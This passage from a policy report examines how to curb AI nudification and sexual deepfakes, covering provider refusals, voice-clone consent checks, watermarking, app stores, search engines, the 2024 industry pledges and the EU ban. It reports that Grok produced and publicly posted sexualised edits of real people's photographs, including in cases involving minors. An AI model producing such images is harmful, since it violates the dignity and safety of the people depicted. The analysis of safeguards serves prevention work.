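xAI has in turn sued users, starting in July 2026 with a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). It has since brought at least two more such suits in federal court. A user can be guilty of a crime while the company is also at fault for making it easy, so neither set of lawsuits settles the other.

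### What a hosted model should refuse

Virginia argues in its lawsuit that most major developers designed their products to prevent sexualised images, but they have not fully succeeded. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women from photographs into bikinis. These chatbots may differ from the product in the lawsuit in scale, and also in publicity, since neither posts its pictures under the woman's own photograph.

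A provider could refuse to edit any photograph of a real person. This would be simple and hard to get around, but it would stop people from restoring a grandparent's portrait or removing a stranger from a holiday picture. Fontana and colleagues recommend a narrower check of the whole conversation, the original photograph and the result before the model posts anything.

The researchers' data give a rough idea of how often this would block acceptable images. Had Grok withheld every picture that their model flagged, it would have blocked the 1,526 confirmed cases and another 1,117 that the human reviewer did not confirm, or about one in 43 of the other image conversations. Many of the 1,117 were probably borderline, since the researchers disagreed about what counted as intimate. A user whose harmless request fails can try another picture or another tool, so this error rate seems tolerable, particularly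 for images that go straight to a public page.

A hosted model can't verify consent by asking the user. Fontana and colleagues could not tell whether the 57 users who claimed to be the person in the picture were telling the truth, and Grok had no better way to check. The provider would do better to refuse sexualised edits of any real person's photograph, including the user's own. Some adults would lose a feature they wanted for themselves, but a 14-year-old could no longer get a fake nude by claiming to be the girl in the photograph.

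### Whether to clone a voice without proof of consent

Consent is easier to check for a voice. A cloning service can ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and compare the recording with the uploaded sample. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six cloning products in 2025 and found that four asked users only to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice.

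Requiring the speaker to read aloud a sentence chosen by the voice-cloning service would probably have hindered Dazhon Darien, the Pikesville forger, because he would have needed the principal to read it. Darien could have looked for a service without this check, or for an open-weight speech model, but he was an amateur. Some people who have lost their voices to illness want a clone made from old recordings but can't read a sentence aloud, so a service needs another way for them to prove who they are.

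Marking the output could help after a fake has spread. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also required providers of older generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. If Darien's clip had carried a mark that survived editing and reposting, the school district might have cleared the principal in days. A missing mark would prove nothing, because a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one.

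### Stores, advertisers and payment firms

Teenagers who make this material mostly get the tools from app stores, and regulators have begun to press the stores and other companies that carry them. On 2 December, the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked the Apple and Google app stores, Google Search and Meta what they had done to stop such apps from spreading, and specifically about downloads by minors.

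Search engines may deserve more attention than they get. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on pages that put a person's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. An ordinary search for somebody's name can therefore lead to an advertisement for making a fake of them. The researchers want search engines to drop all results for a domain once the authorities have seized it.

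Cutting off payments does less to stop a teenager's first fake, because some sites make one for free. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it for its content, eight began generating a nude without payment, and six showed the result for free. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, says an email address is enough to sign up. But free samples cost the operator money, and it can't offer them for long if no customer can pay. Pressure from payment firms has also worked before, on the model-sharing site that banned models of real people in 2025.

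Critics of such measures say users will move elsewhere. When Reddit closed its original deepfakes forum in 2018, many members went to MrDeepFakes, which became the largest site of its kind. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro in which a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. Both examples concern people committed enough to join a forum, so they are weak evidence of how casual makers would respond.

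### The promises of 2024

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, adopted child safety principles that the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human had drawn up. The companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, to test models before release for the ability to produce it, and to remove services that nudify pictures of children from their platforms and search results. xAI and Apple were not among the ten. The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties.

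Amazon has visibly acted on the first promise. Its searches of training data produced most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025. But NCMEC told Bloomberg that it could not act on those reports because Amazon had not said where the pictures came from. Outsiders can't easily check whether the other companies kept their promises about training data and testing, because that work is done inside the companies.

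The promise to remove the tools is easier to check, and the advertisements on Meta's platforms and the apps in Google's store show that neither company has kept it well. A tool that accepts any photograph will accept one of a 14-year-old, so the companies could only weakly defend themselves by saying they promised to remove only services for pictures of children. The model-sharing site had also signed, but did not ban models of real people until a year later.

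In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". That condition allows a company to keep the images and still claim to have met the commitment.

### Suits and bans aimed at the tools

Governments and companies have also gone after the tools directly. The table gives the main actions outside the Grok case.

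| Action | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's lawsuit, August 2024 | The operators of 16 nudification sites | By mid-2025 ten sites were offline or closed to Californians, and one operator had settled |
| Meta's lawsuit in Hong Kong, June 2025 | A company that advertised nudification apps on Meta's platforms | Advertisements for other tools continued through 2026 |
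| San Francisco's letters, 16 July 2026 | 13 face-swapping apps in the Apple and Google stores | In October, testers could still get dozens of apps capable of nudification from each store |
| US state laws | Companies that supply the tools | Four states have such laws, by Ding and colleagues' reading |
| UK offences | Making or supplying tools for fake intimate images | The Home Office published police guidance on 15 October 2026 |
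| EU ban | AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or CSAM | In force since 2 December 2026 |

San Francisco's lawsuit shows both the value and the limits of suing operators. City Attorney David Chiu said the 16 sites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. In October 2026, the ten most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits. The lists differ and the figures are estimates, but they give no sign that two years of legal action reduced the trade overall, though it may have kept the trade from growing faster.

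Chiu probably turned to the app stores because Apple and Google are much easier to find than an anonymous operator. Fowler reports that Chiu's July letters demanded the removal of 13 apps that can produce sexual deepfakes. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also strengthens his position. It lets public lawyers sue a firm that keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography business for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. Whether a face-swapping app with other uses counts as such a business is debatable.

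In Britain, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) explains how police can use new offences that cover nudification tools. These offences make suppliers criminally liable, whereas the EU relies mainly on fines. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover could hurt Apple or Google, but may have little effect on an operator who hides behind a shell company.

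The EU ban applies to systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* reports that the May 2026 deal on the ban also covered systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The maker of a general image editor can therefore break the law even without advertising it for nudification. But many of the pictures in the Grok study put people in revealing clothes without showing intimate parts, so the ban may not cover them.

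The Act's duties for users do not cover purely personal, non-professional use, so a boy with a fake on his phone remains a matter for criminal law or his school. The ban also applies to AI systems, and model weights without an interface may not count as one. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. That could help against an operator who builds a site around such a model, but would do little against a man who uses one alone.

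On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. Austria's Green party said in a statement that the country had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites had been able to prepare since the regulation took effect in July.

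Enforcers will also have trouble proving violations. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box saying that the person in the photograph has agreed. Mantzarlis tested with an invented person to avoid harming a real one, but the ban protects only real people, so a site could argue that this shows no violation. The article suggests giving testers legal protection to use photographs that volunteers have donated. A site that made a nude image of a volunteer who had expressly refused consent would struggle to defend its tick-box.

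Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it has not yet enforced the DSA. The question is fair for X, but the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, many of them outside the EU. The DSA can make Google remove a link to such a site. Under the AI Act, authorities can also act against the site itself, if they can find its operator or persuade its hosting companies to cut it off.

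In October the EU accounted for 6.3 million of the 38 million visits to the ten sites, about one in six. If that share falls over the next few months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably turning casual users away. However, some visitors may use VPNs to appear to be in another country, which would lower the EU's share without reducing use. Yearly polls of European students would help show whether fewer of them hear about fake nudes at school.
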